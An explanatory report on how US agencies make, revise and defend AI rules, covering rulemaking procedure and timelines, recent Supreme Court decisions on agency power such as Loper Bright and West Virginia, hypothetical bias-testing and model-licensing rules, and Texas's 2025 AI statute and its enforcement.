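# Can agencies keep AI rules current when legislatures act rarely and courts defer less?

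## How an AI rule is made, revised and struck down

In the United States, legislatures write the broad terms of a law and often leave the details to administrative agencies, the government bodies that carry laws out. The Food and Drug Administration is one, and a state attorney general's office can act as one. Agencies issue far more binding rules than legislatures pass laws. *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar 2025) quotes a tally for 2014 of more than 3,500 binding federal rules, compared with 224 new laws from Congress.

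AI systems change within months, but legislatures seldom revisit the subject. AI regulation therefore relies heavily on *delegations*, which are grants of power to an agency to make binding rules on a stated subject. Delegations have become less secure. Federal courts have read agencies' powers more narrowly since 2022, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Many states have also tightened control of their own agencies. How well an AI rule holds up under these conditions depends to a surprising degree on ordinary procedure, most of which predates AI regulation by decades.

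### One requirement at three levels

A hypothetical act of Congress requires anyone who sells an AI system that ranks job applicants to test it for bias first, using a method that the Labor Department "shall define by rule." This is an *express delegation* because Congress has named the question the department is to settle.

The department then writes a rule. Sellers must run their system on at least 1,000 past applications, compare its choices across sex and race, and repeat the test every year. A seller who ignores the rule breaks the law, just as if Congress had picked the number 1,000 itself. Last, department staff publish guidance listing datasets they consider good enough for the test. Guidance isn't binding, so a seller may use another dataset and argue that it satisfies the rule, though most will use one from the list.

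When better datasets appear, staff update the list within days or weeks. But when sellers replace résumé-scoring software with AI agents that interview people, a test on old paper applications measures very little. The department must then amend the rule, which takes about a year from the published draft, plus the time spent drafting. Suppose the newest agents find one suitable person and offer them the job without ranking anyone. The department could argue that choosing one person out of many is a kind of ranking, but a court will decide for itself whether that is right. If the court disagrees, only Congress can extend the law to cover these agents, and that may take years or never happen.

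How hard the requirement is to undo also depends on its legal form. A new administration can withdraw guidance on its first day, but it needs a full rulemaking procedure to repeal a rule and a vote of Congress to remove a statute.

### Proposal, comments, reply, publication

That full procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The Congressional Research Service describes its common form, "notice and comment," in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). Agencies rarely use the trial-like "formal" version. Congress can also add steps for a particular agency, such as hearings or detailed findings. Ballotpedia's *Rulemaking* lists this mixture as hybrid rulemaking.

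The agency drafts the rule and, if it is significant, sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that checks rules against the president's priorities and reviews their estimated costs and benefits. Independent commissions, whose members have some legal protection from the president, used to skip this stage. In February 2025 President Trump ordered them to submit their rules too.

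Next the agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, stating its legal authority and either the proposed text or the issues at stake. Anyone may comment, commonly for 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider the comments and answer the significant points, and it may change the text, sometimes a great deal. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compared 954 proposals with their final versions, sentence by sentence, and found that 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognizable form. The study matched wording, so it counts a heavily rewritten obligation as gone, and the share that survives in substance is presumably higher. Still, a company that builds its compliance program around a draft takes a risk. So does an agency that changes the text too much, because courts can throw out a final rule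 that nobody could have foreseen from the proposal.

The agency publishes the final rule in the *Federal Register* with a statement of its basis and purpose. Under *5 U.S.C. § 553*, as published by FindLaw, the rule normally cannot take effect for at least 30 days. The wait is 60 days for a "major" rule, roughly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. Congress can cancel a new rule during this period, or for some time after it, by a joint resolution that the president signs. The agency may not then issue substantially the same rule unless Congress authorizes it.

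The APA's most awkward feature for AI is that it has no shorter procedure for small updates. An agency must amend or repeal a rule by the same procedure it used to issue it. To require 2,000 test applications instead of 1,000, the Labor Department would have to publish a notice, take comments and give a reasoned reply.

### Ways round the procedure

An agency may skip notice and comment when it finds "good cause" that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." Courts read this exception narrowly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Aviation Administration won its case over helicopter safety rules in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Agencies have lost when they offered speculation instead of evidence, or when they waited six to eight months to act on the supposed emergency. An agency that skipped comments merely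 because AI changes quickly would probably lose too. That speed is an ongoing condition, and judges want to see a particular harm that would occur during the comment period.

Agencies that claim good cause often issue an *interim final rule*, which binds people at once, and accept comments afterwards. A *direct final rule* takes effect on a set date unless somebody objects. It suits uncontroversial changes but probably not AI rules, since somebody is likely to object to any of them.

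*Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that agencies issued 128 of the 1,177 major rules of January 2013 to January 2025 as interim or direct final rules, with no prior proposal. Outside the pandemic, the number never passed ten in a year. Of the 116 interim rules, 64 never received a final version, so interim rules are often permanent in practice. Such a rule has the same legal force as any other while it stands, but a court that rejects the agency's finding of good cause may nullify it, however sensible its content. The agency can lower that risk by taking comments afterwards and issuing a final rule. The limits may also be loosening. According to *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024), the Supreme Court suggested in a 2020 case about contraceptive coverage that an interim rule with later comments might satisfy the APA even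 without good cause.

Justia's *5 U.S.C. § 553* (2023) exempts some subjects from the procedure, including military and foreign affairs functions, grants and contracts. Agencies may therefore be able to avoid the procedure when they can tie an AI rule to national security or government purchasing.

States usually have a separate category of *emergency rules* that expire after a set time. In California they last 180 days unless the agency extends them or completes the ordinary procedure. In Texas they last 120 days and can be extended once for 60 days.

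Guidance needs no comment period either. In federal law it covers interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads a statute, and policy statements, in which it describes how it plans to use its discretion. Issuing guidance saves the agency most of a year, but guidance lacks the force of law. In court, the agency must show that a company broke the statute or a rule, and it cannot rest its case on the guidance.

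The remaining option is case-by-case enforcement, in which an agency brings an action under an existing statute and other companies infer from the outcome what the law allows. But an order binds only the company in the case and comes after the harm. The agency also cannot use enforcement to create a duty that the law does not already contain. Many cases settle, which leaves the legal question open.

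### How state procedure differs

State procedure acts follow the same sequence of draft, comments and final text. They differ mostly in who else has a say. In California, the independent Office of Administrative Law has thirty working days to check a regulation for legal authority, necessity and clarity, among other things, and can send it back. In Illinois, a joint committee of twelve legislators reviews proposed rules and can block one by a three-fifths vote. In New Jersey, most rules lapse after seven years unless the agency readopts them. An expiry date guarantees a fresh look, which suits AI, but it also allows opponents to let a rule lapse by doing nothing. A few states go further and require *legislative ratification*, a vote of the legislature before some rules take effect.

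Legislatures also differ in how often they meet. A full-time legislature, such as California's, meets for most of the year, and many of its members have no other main job. Members of a part-time legislature meet for a few weeks or months and have other work. A biennial legislature, such as Texas's, holds a regular session only every second year, though the governor may call a special session in between. California legislators could correct a faulty definition of "AI system" within a session, while the same mistake might stand for close to two years in Texas.

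### How long rulemaking takes

The best recent figures come from Bednar, who followed 5,161 nonroutine federal rulemakings that 152 agencies began during the first terms of George W. Bush, Obama and Trump. Agencies took an average of 292 days to get from published proposal to finished final text, and they completed 64% of the rules before the president's term ended. The full process takes longer, because Bednar left out the months or years of drafting before publication and stopped counting when the agency sent its final text to OIRA or, for unfinished rules, when the president's term ended.

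Older studies also suggest that a typical rulemaking takes about a year. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) summarizes work by Jason and Susan Yackee, who found a median of twelve months and a mean of eighteen. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* gives a median of 401 days for some 360 rulemakings. Nearly half took less than a year, but about one in nine took more than five years. The newest figure, a median of 168 days in FR Tracker's *Regulatory Velocity*, is weak evidence. It rests on 100 rules, nearly half from the Transportation Department, whose entries include many routine aircraft safety directives. The site also pairs some proposals with final rules published one to four days later, which looks like a matching error.

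AI rules seem likely to take longer than most, since they tend to be new, expensive and contested. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants faster regulation, found that economically significant rules took 41% longer than average. Those that began with an extra round of public questions, before any draft existed, averaged 4.4 years. The extra round may not have caused the delay, though. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that agencies may add it when they already expect trouble.

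The compulsory steps for a major rule take roughly nine months, even if the agency has already written the final text. Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, puts a typical White House review at about two and a half months, and a major rule usually goes through it twice, as a proposal and as a final text. The comment period adds 60 days, and the wait before the rule takes effect adds another 60. For a minor rule that skips White House review, the compulsory steps can fit into two or three months.

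The rest goes on drafting, analysis, replies to comments and politics, where staffing matters a great deal. Bednar scored agencies on the size, expertise and experience of their policy staff. At any given moment, an agency one standard deviation above average was 57% more likely to finish a pending rule, and one equally far below was about 26% less likely. Close presidential control did little for the low-scoring agencies. Patricia Zettler, a former deputy general counsel at the Department of Health and Human Services, warned at a National Academies workshop that staff shortages and changes in administrative law may slow the regulation of emerging technologies (*Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making*, 2025).

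The White House can also shorten the process, at present mainly for repeals. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the good cause exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. That October, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, OIRA cut its maximum review time from 120 days to 28 for deregulatory actions, and to 14 for some of them. Some agencies have resisted pressure to skip public comment broadly, according to Just Security's *Trump Administration’s Deregulatory Playbook*. Even so, a federal agency can now get a repeal through White House review faster than an update that adds duties.

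### Review of an agency's reasoning

Sellers of hiring software can challenge the bias-testing rule on two grounds. They can argue that it exceeds the agency's legal power, because Congress wrote "ranks" and an interviewing agent ranks nobody. Since 2024, federal judges have decided such questions without deferring to the agency. Sellers can also argue that the agency's reasoning was poor. The APA requires courts to set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious," but judges still give agencies latitude on this ground. They ask whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself, and they do not substitute their own policy for the agency's.

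Whether an agency is adding a duty or removing one, it must look at the relevant evidence, consider the obvious alternatives and connect the facts to its choice. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary, in part because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency may change a policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, with a fuller explanation where the new policy contradicts earlier findings or people have relied on the old one. This burden looks manageable for AI rules, since a documented change in the technology is a good reason.

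Suppose small firms told the Labor Department that they could not obtain 1,000 past applications, and the final rule did not respond. For decades, as Levin (2025) explains, courts treated the duty to answer comments as part of this review, so a court could strike down the rule for this omission. The department could then answer the objection, keep the number if the evidence supports it, and reissue the rule. A better explanation would not help if the court had ruled that the department lacked the legal power to make the rule.

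Haste seems to make such losses more likely. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, a study of economically significant rules proposed over four years, links faster completion to a higher chance of defeat in court. In Bednar's data, the first Trump administration finished rules fastest, in 260 days on average, and had the highest completion rate, 68%, but he notes that its rules did badly in federal court. Neither finding proves that speed caused the losses, since an administration in a hurry may also choose bolder legal positions.

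### Adaptable and durable

An AI rule is *adaptable* if the people responsible for it can revise it quickly when the technology changes. The measure is the time from when an agency or legislature decides the text is out of date to when the new text binds anyone. By that measure, the 1,000-application test is fairly slow to revise and the list of datasets is very fast, though the list is never binding.

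A rule is *durable* if it withstands courts, legislatures and changes of administration. A court can strike it down because the agency lacked the power to make it or reasoned badly. Legislators can cancel it, rewrite the statute it rests on or, in some states, let it expire. A new administration can repeal it or stop enforcing it, and stopping enforcement usually requires no procedure. Many AI rules are too new to have faced a lawsuit or an election. Their durability has to be judged by how plainly the statute covers the question the agency answered and how many people would have to agree to undo the answer.

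## Four Supreme Court decisions on agency power, 2022 to 2026

*Chevron* deference helped federal agencies in court when they applied old statutes to new technology. The Supreme Court has ended that deference, and most of the justices now start out skeptical when an agency claims very large powers. The four main decisions concern coal plants, herring boats, telephone subsidies and tariffs. None is about AI, but together they largely determine which federal AI rules can survive a lawsuit. State courts follow their own rules on deference, which several legislatures have changed.

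### *West Virginia*: clear permission for major questions

In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut carbon dioxide emissions from existing power plants. The Clean Air Act told the agency to set limits that reflected the "best system of emission reduction." Under earlier rules, a "system" usually meant something a plant could do on its own site, such as burning fuel more cleanly. The EPA now counted shifting the whole grid away from coal as a system. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), some plants would have had to produce less power, switch to cleaner sources, or buy power from them.

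The plan never took effect, but it reached the Supreme Court after an appeals court rejected the first Trump administration's reasons for repealing it. The justices held, six to three, that the EPA had exceeded its power. The dictionary meaning of "system" could have covered the plan, but the majority required more under the *major questions doctrine*, the rule that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. As the Congressional Research Service (2022) summarizes the test, judges should hesitate to accept an agency's claim of power when its history and breadth, or its economic and political significance, are extraordinary, because Congress rarely grants such power in vague or modest words.

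The justices have never fixed a threshold. They used similar reasoning against a pandemic eviction ban worth nearly $50 billion, a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers and, in 2023, the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. One of the warning signs, a new use of the statute, is present almost every time an agency applies an old law to AI. But novelty alone has not been enough to strike down a rule, and the actions in the cases above were also very broad. An old safety law could probably support a rule on AI in one kind of machine, but a rule for the whole AI industry would be much more like the Clean Power Plan.

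### *Loper Bright*: the end of *Chevron*

The *Chevron* rule came from a 1984 case about the same Clean Air Act. Congress had required companies to get permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution, but had not said whether a source was one machine or a whole factory. The EPA chose the factory, so a company could install a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld that choice with a two-step test. Judges first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had not, they accepted the agency's answer as long as it was reasonable, even if they would have read the statute differently. The agency could also change its answer later and issue a new rule without a new law from Congress.

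Fishing companies brought the cases that ended this deference. Federal fisheries law lets regulators require boats to carry observers who collect data on the catch. It names three groups of vessels that must pay for the observers, and the Atlantic herring fleet as such is not one of them. A 2020 rule still made some herring boats hire observers at up to $710 a day, which regulators expected to cut owners' returns by as much as 20%. One appeals court thought the law left "some question" about whether regulators could do this, so it deferred to the agency.

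The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* 6–3 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), though Justice Jackson took no part in one of the two joined cases. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the APA, which tells the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law." He wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and that judges must find it. He reasoned that a gap in a statute may be accidental, so it does not prove that Congress meant to let the agency choose. The Court did not decide whether herring boats had to pay for onboard observers, and sent the cases back to the lower courts to read the fisheries law without deference.

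Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress knows its statutes will have gaps and would rather have experts fill them than judges. One of her examples was whether a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under drug law. Roberts answered that courts handle technical subjects all the time, with help from the parties and the agency. AI will test that answer, since judges may have to decide whether a word Congress chose before chatbots existed covers them. A fixed meaning can still cover new inventions, as a law on vehicles covers electric cars. But if new technology makes a second-best reading more useful, an agency can no longer adopt it for that reason.

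Judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy, as the APA requires. If the Commerce Department finds that AI models above a certain size can help people make dangerous pathogens, a court asks only whether the evidence reasonably supports that finding.

Judges may also give weight to an agency's reading of a law when they find it persuasive. Lawyers call this *Skidmore* respect, after a 1944 case. The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. The Supreme Court added that a reading may be especially useful if it dates from the time of the statute and has stayed the same since. AI rules seldom qualify, because an agency applying a 1970s law to AI for the first time does so about fifty years after the law passed, and each change of position makes its record less consistent. Agencies are most likely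 to earn this respect for readings that rest on technical facts they know well.

Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also remain good law, so a challenger cannot reopen them merely because courts no longer use that method. It is less clear whether an agency may now abandon a reading that a court upheld as reasonable but did not find to be the best.

For AI, the most important remaining source of agency discretion is a statute that grants it outright. Roberts's examples include a wage law that exempts certain home companions, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary" of Labor, and a nuclear safety law that lets a commission define a "substantial safety hazard." Broader words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" can also give an agency flexibility. The best reading of such statutes is that Congress wanted the agency to choose.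 The judge must confirm that the delegation is constitutional, determine its limits and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.

### Late challenges after *Corner Post*

Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court made old rules easier to challenge. In 2011 the Federal Reserve capped the fees that shops pay banks on debit-card purchases. Corner Post, a convenience store in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and sued over the rule in 2021 (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Most suits against the federal government must begin within six years, and the government argued that the time had run out in 2017. In *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, the justices held, six to three, that the period begins only when the rule injures the plaintiff (SCOTUSblog).

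A rule can therefore face its first lawsuit decades after an agency issues it, if challengers can find a business that the rule has only recently affected. That will seldom be hard in AI, where new companies appear constantly. Congress can prevent such late suits by setting a deadline that runs from the agency's action. Certain challenges under the Clean Water Act, for example, must begin within 120 days of the action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims*.

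*Corner Post* probably matters less for a new AI rule that an agency revises every two or three years, since opponents can sue over each new version anyway. It matters more for old, general rules that agencies now apply to AI and that no court has reviewed. Challengers can sue over those rules, and courts will not defer to the agency's reading of the statute.

### *Consumers' Research*: how much Congress may hand over

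Under *Loper Bright*, judges must respect delegations that are constitutional. The *nondelegation doctrine* limits these delegations by barring Congress from giving away its legislative power. In practice, Congress may leave a great deal to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935. But in 2019 four justices showed interest in a stricter test, and opponents of federal agencies looked for a case to bring.

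Congress requires telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that supports phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the carriers' contribution rate every quarter, using estimates from the private company that administers the fund. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress had to set a numerical cap on it. A federal appeals court found the scheme unconstitutional because it combined a broad delegation to the FCC with a role for the private company.

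The justices reversed that decision in June 2025, again by six votes to three, with Justice Kagan writing for the majority. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, they found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the company gave only nonbinding advice. Under the test in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Congress must make clear the general policy the agency should pursue and the boundaries of its power, but it need not set a numerical cap. The decision is a useful precedent for AI because the FCC changes the contribution rate four times a year and the scheme still survived a constitutional challenge.

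Courts may apply the test more strictly when a statute gives an agency more power. In a concurring opinion, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the acceptable degree of discretion "varies according to the scope of the power congressionally conferred." Lower courts may develop this idea further, according to an analysis in the Yale Journal on Regulation. A statute that let an agency approve or forbid every advanced AI model would need to include firmer guidance than one that let it set the format of a safety report.

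### *Learning Resources*: six votes, but three for the doctrine

The fourth decision, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), tested the major questions doctrine against a president. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring a national emergency. In 2025 President Trump relied on those words to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. According to the Court, he raised one duty on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% within a week of imposing it, and to 125% the next day. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

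In February 2026 the justices held, six to three, that the 1977 Act does not authorize tariffs. All six in the majority agreed that a power to "regulate" does not include a power to tax. When Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and caps the rate, limits the time or requires an investigation first. The Act had none of these, and no earlier president had used it for tariffs.

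Of the six justices in the majority, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of the opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result using what Kagan called the "ordinary tools of statutory interpretation." Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. They read "regulate importation" to include duties and would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine.

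This split didn't weaken *West Virginia*. All six justices in its majority are still on the Court, and they accept the doctrine for domestic agencies, though they disagree about its reach and strength. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly before it gives away extraordinary power, although he added that no magic words are necessary. A phrase such as "tax on imported goods" would have been enough. Barrett sees the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context, so less obvious clues can satisfy her. An agency that writes domestic AI rules under a broad old statute should therefore expect six skeptical justices, while a president who restricts AI for foreign policy reasons may face fewer.

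The president could change the tariffs overnight, but they lasted roughly a year. Kavanaugh thought the president could reimpose most of them under other statutes. The majority replied that those statutes have limits and procedures that the 1977 Act lacks. Rates set under those statutes would be slower to change but much harder to challenge in court.

### The questions a court now asks

No single opinion sets out the whole sequence. Combined, the decisions lead a federal court to ask roughly these questions when somebody challenges a rule:

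1. Did the challenger sue in time, counting from its own injury?
2. Is the power that the agency claims so broad, novel or costly that Congress would have granted it only in clear terms? If so, did Congress do that?
3. What is the best reading of the statute? The judge decides this independently, follows earlier holdings and gives the agency's view whatever weight its reasoning earns.
4. Does the statute, on that reading, leave the point to the agency? If so, has Congress supplied a general policy and boundaries?
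5. Is the rule inside those boundaries?
6. Did the agency follow the required procedure, rely on evidence and explain its choice?

Judges may address the questions in a different order or decide a case on only one of them. Questions 2 to 5 concern the agency's legal power, and courts answer them without deference. Courts defer much to the agency only on question 6.

### One licensing rule under two statutes

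Suppose the Commerce Department adopts a rule that requires a company to get a license before it releases any AI model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The department grants the license only if the model passes tests of how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. The department has taken comments, answered them and gathered strong evidence.

In the first version, the department relies on an imaginary 1972 act that lets it set "reasonable standards for the safety of commercial products." A start-up founded eight years after the rule can still sue, because the six-year limit for suing runs from when the rule first affected it. A license requirement amounts to a veto over the main products of a large industry, and the department has never used the act to license anything in fifty years. Under *West Virginia*, it therefore needs clear authorization, and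 "reasonable standards" is unlikely to be clear enough.

The three justices who don't use the doctrine might be more receptive. Two of them, Kagan and Sotomayor, read broad safety language generously in the vaccine case. But all three could also reason as they did about tariffs. Congress mentions licenses explicitly when it wants them, as it did for nuclear plants and broadcasters, so a law that mentions only "standards" does not seem to authorize them. The department would probably lose, and only Congress could then revive the rule. The department's evidence about weapons would not help, because the court would never consider whether the rule was sensible.

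The 1972 act would still be useful for smaller rules. If the department required talking toys to have an off switch for the chatbot, a court would probably see no major question. It would read the act for itself, find that toys are commercial products, and accept that "reasonable" leaves the department some choice about switches.

In the second version, Congress passes a new act that requires a license to release any AI model trained with more computation than a threshold the department "shall set by rule." The department must also define, by rule, the tests necessary to protect the public from weapons capable of mass casualties. The department's power is as large as before, but Congress has now granted it in plain words, so the major questions doctrine is no obstacle. The judge reads the act independently and concludes that Congress left both the threshold and the tests to the department.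 The act very likely satisfies *Consumers' Research* because it has a policy, protecting the public from such weapons, and boundaries, since it covers only models above the threshold and only this one danger.

The remaining dispute is over whether 10<sup>26</sup> was a reasonable number and whether the department properly addressed the comments. If the department lost on those grounds, it could fix its explanation.

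The second act also makes updating easier. If developers learn to reach the same dangerous abilities with a tenth of the computation, the department can lower the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>. That takes another rulemaking, or about a year, but no new reading of the law. Developers might instead begin to get those abilities by giving models far more computation after training, while they answer questions. Because Congress wrote about training, a court would probably not let the department count that computation. The department would also exceed its power if it refused a license because a model might put people out of work.

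### How much latitude express delegation gives

Lawyers on both sides of the *Chevron* debate have said that little changed for delegations of the second kind. *After Chevron* (2024), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that agencies' power to set standards never depended on *Chevron* where Congress expressly granted them discretion. On this account, the old rule affected only the fairly narrow set of cases where a judge disagreed with an agency's reading but found it reasonable. The Cato Institute, which had urged the Court to overrule *Chevron*, also says judges should treat true delegations just as they did before.

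Others expect judges to check closely whether agencies stay within their delegated power, and a Supreme Court decision from the spring of 2026 supports them. Federal law lets judges shorten a prison sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons," and Congress told the U.S. Sentencing Commission to describe what those reasons are, which is about as explicit as a delegation can be. The commission decided that some changes in sentencing law could count, even where Congress had not applied them to people already in prison. As the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Lenity After Loper Bright* (2026) explains, the justices held in *Rutherford v. United States* that this view was inconsistent with the statute. Justice Barrett's majority opinion cited *Loper Bright* on the limits of the commission's power.

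*Consumers' Research* also limited an agency's power, although the agency won. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, Kagan cited *Loper Bright* and read the FCC's powers more narrowly than its opponents had. The narrow limits helped save the statute because they showed that Congress had guided the agency, but the FCC must now stay within them. An AI agency could likewise win a constitutional challenge but have less room to update its rules.

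Decisions in the lower courts are mixed. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation reports that the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited *Loper Bright* repeatedly when it struck down part of an Energy Department formula for the fuel economy of electric cars. Another appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* in January 2025 to strike down the FCC's net neutrality rules. But in *Lopez v. Bondi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let stand a panel ruling that had upheld an immigration board's conclusion about petty larceny. Judge Bumatay wrote separately to warn about how courts were using *Skidmore* respect and older precedents. If judges find agencies' readings persuasive as often as they once found them reasonable, *Loper Bright* will change fewer results than its critics feared. We can't estimate from these cases how often agencies win, because the foundation campaigns against judicial deference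 and chooses which cases to publicize, and strong agency rules that nobody challenges never appear in court records.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Judges appear willing to let an agency set a number, test or list that Congress told it to write, but much less willing to let it decide what the surrounding words mean. The deciding question in *Rutherford* was whether the statute covered a category of reasons at all, and a dispute over whether an old definition covers a new kind of AI system would have the same form. An agency with an express delegation can therefore be fairly confident that courts will uphold a revised threshold, but less confident that they will let it extend the rule to something Congress did not describe.

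On October 13, 2026, the Supreme Court heard a case about the layer that agencies can change fastest, their explanations of their own rules. Kendrick Beaird received a longer recommended sentence for illegal gun possession because his pistol had a 17-round magazine. The sentencing guidelines refer to a "large capacity" magazine, but only the Sentencing Commission's commentary gives the number that defines one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices to Consider Deference Courts Owe to Sentencing Guidance* (2026). Under *Stinson v. United States* (1993), courts must follow the commentary unless it is inconsistent with the guideline. The federal defenders' notice *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) reports that appeals courts disagree about whether *Stinson* still applies after *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). In *Kisor*, the justices told judges to accept an agency's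 reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's considered expertise.

*Beaird v. United States* should have little direct effect on agencies that write AI rules, because it concerns criminal sentences and those agencies already work under the stricter *Kisor* test. But Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court to Revisit Stinson Deference* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the reasoning of *Loper Bright* reaches beyond administrative law. If the justices extend that reasoning to the Sentencing Commission's commentary, challengers will have a stronger argument that the Court should also overrule *Kisor*. Without *Kisor*, an AI agency that puts a broad term in its rule and defines it in explanatory notes would have to persuade a judge that its definition was the best one.

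## Texas and Arizona: legislatures that sit for part of the time

A federal agency can begin a rulemaking at any time of year, but a state legislature can change a statute only while it is in session, and most are out of session for more than half the year. Texas wrote its main AI rules into a statute in 2025 and gave no agency the power to revise them. In Arizona, some legislators said in February 2026 that a part-time body could not keep up with AI. Four months later, the legislature passed a bill that would have made it harder for state agencies to write AI rules.

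### When legislatures meet

Forty-six state legislatures hold a regular session every year, according to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*. The other four, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, hold one only in odd-numbered years. Their constitutions also cap the session's length. Texas allows 140 days, and *Legislative Session Length* (2016), a table by the National Conference of State Legislatures, lists 120 for Nevada, 90 for Montana and 80 for North Dakota.

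A legislature can meet every year without being full-time. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) counts ten full-time legislatures, fourteen part-time ones and twenty-six hybrids, including those of Texas and Arizona. Members of a hybrid legislature spend about 74% of a full-time job on legislative work and earn $41,110 a year on average, so most need other income. Staff matters at least as much for a technical subject like AI. A hybrid legislature has 469 employees on average, compared with 1,250 in a full-time one and 160 in a part-time one. The average session lasts about four and a half months in Arizona and eight and a half in California, according to the Pew Research Center.

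Governors can shorten the gap between sessions by calling legislators back. The Texas governor may call any number of special sessions, but each lasts at most 30 days and legislators can pass laws only on subjects he has named (Community Impact, 2019). The Texas Tribune's *Does the Texas Legislature work full time?* (2018) adds that a special session does not guarantee any action. Governor Greg Abbott called two in the summer of 2025, on subjects including congressional districts and flood relief, but AI was not among them. A faulty definition in an AI statute is unlikely to be named as a subject unless it causes a scandal.

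### What Texas put in its statute

The first version of the Texas AI bill, HB 1709 of December 2024, would have required companies to test high-risk AI systems before using them. Its replacement, HB 149, dropped that requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was reintroduced to State House*. The Senate approved the new bill 31–0, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 121–17. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

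The Texas Legislature's final text of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* consists mainly of bans. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Nobody may do so with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of infringing people's constitutional rights. It also bans systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior and then treating them worse in unrelated settings. Government bodies and health care providers must tell people when they use AI in dealing with them.

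These bans will age slowly because the act has few technical details that can go out of date. It sets no computing-power threshold and lists no approved datasets. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which covers a résumé filter, a chatbot and an agent that books flights.

The drawback is that the act requires very little of a company that means no harm. If a chatbot drifts into encouraging a depressed user to kill himself because its developer trained it to agree with people and keep them talking, the ban probably does not apply, since the developer did not intend that result. Likewise, a hiring system that rejects far more women than men does not break the law on that evidence alone, because under the act a disparate impact is not enough to show intent. The legislature would have to vote again to close either gap.

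One part of the act changes without a legislative vote. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risk. The act names the "most recent version" of a generative AI profile by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, so the defense changes when NIST revises the profile. This lets the legislature keep the statute current with little work, but Texas has no control over what NIST writes, and a federal administration could weaken the profile or stop updating it.

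### Who enforces the act

Only the attorney general can enforce the bans, and private citizens cannot sue. His office collects complaints through a website and can demand documents from the company, such as a description of its training data or safeguards. If he finds a violation, he must notify the company in writing and wait 60 days before suing. If the company fixes the problem and documents the fix in that time, he cannot sue.

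Otherwise a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the company could have cured, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it could not. A continuing violation can add as much as $40,000 a day. The statute sets these amounts, so they will stay the same until legislators change them, however large AI companies become. Once a court has found a violation, the agency that licenses the offender may add its own penalty if the attorney general recommends it.

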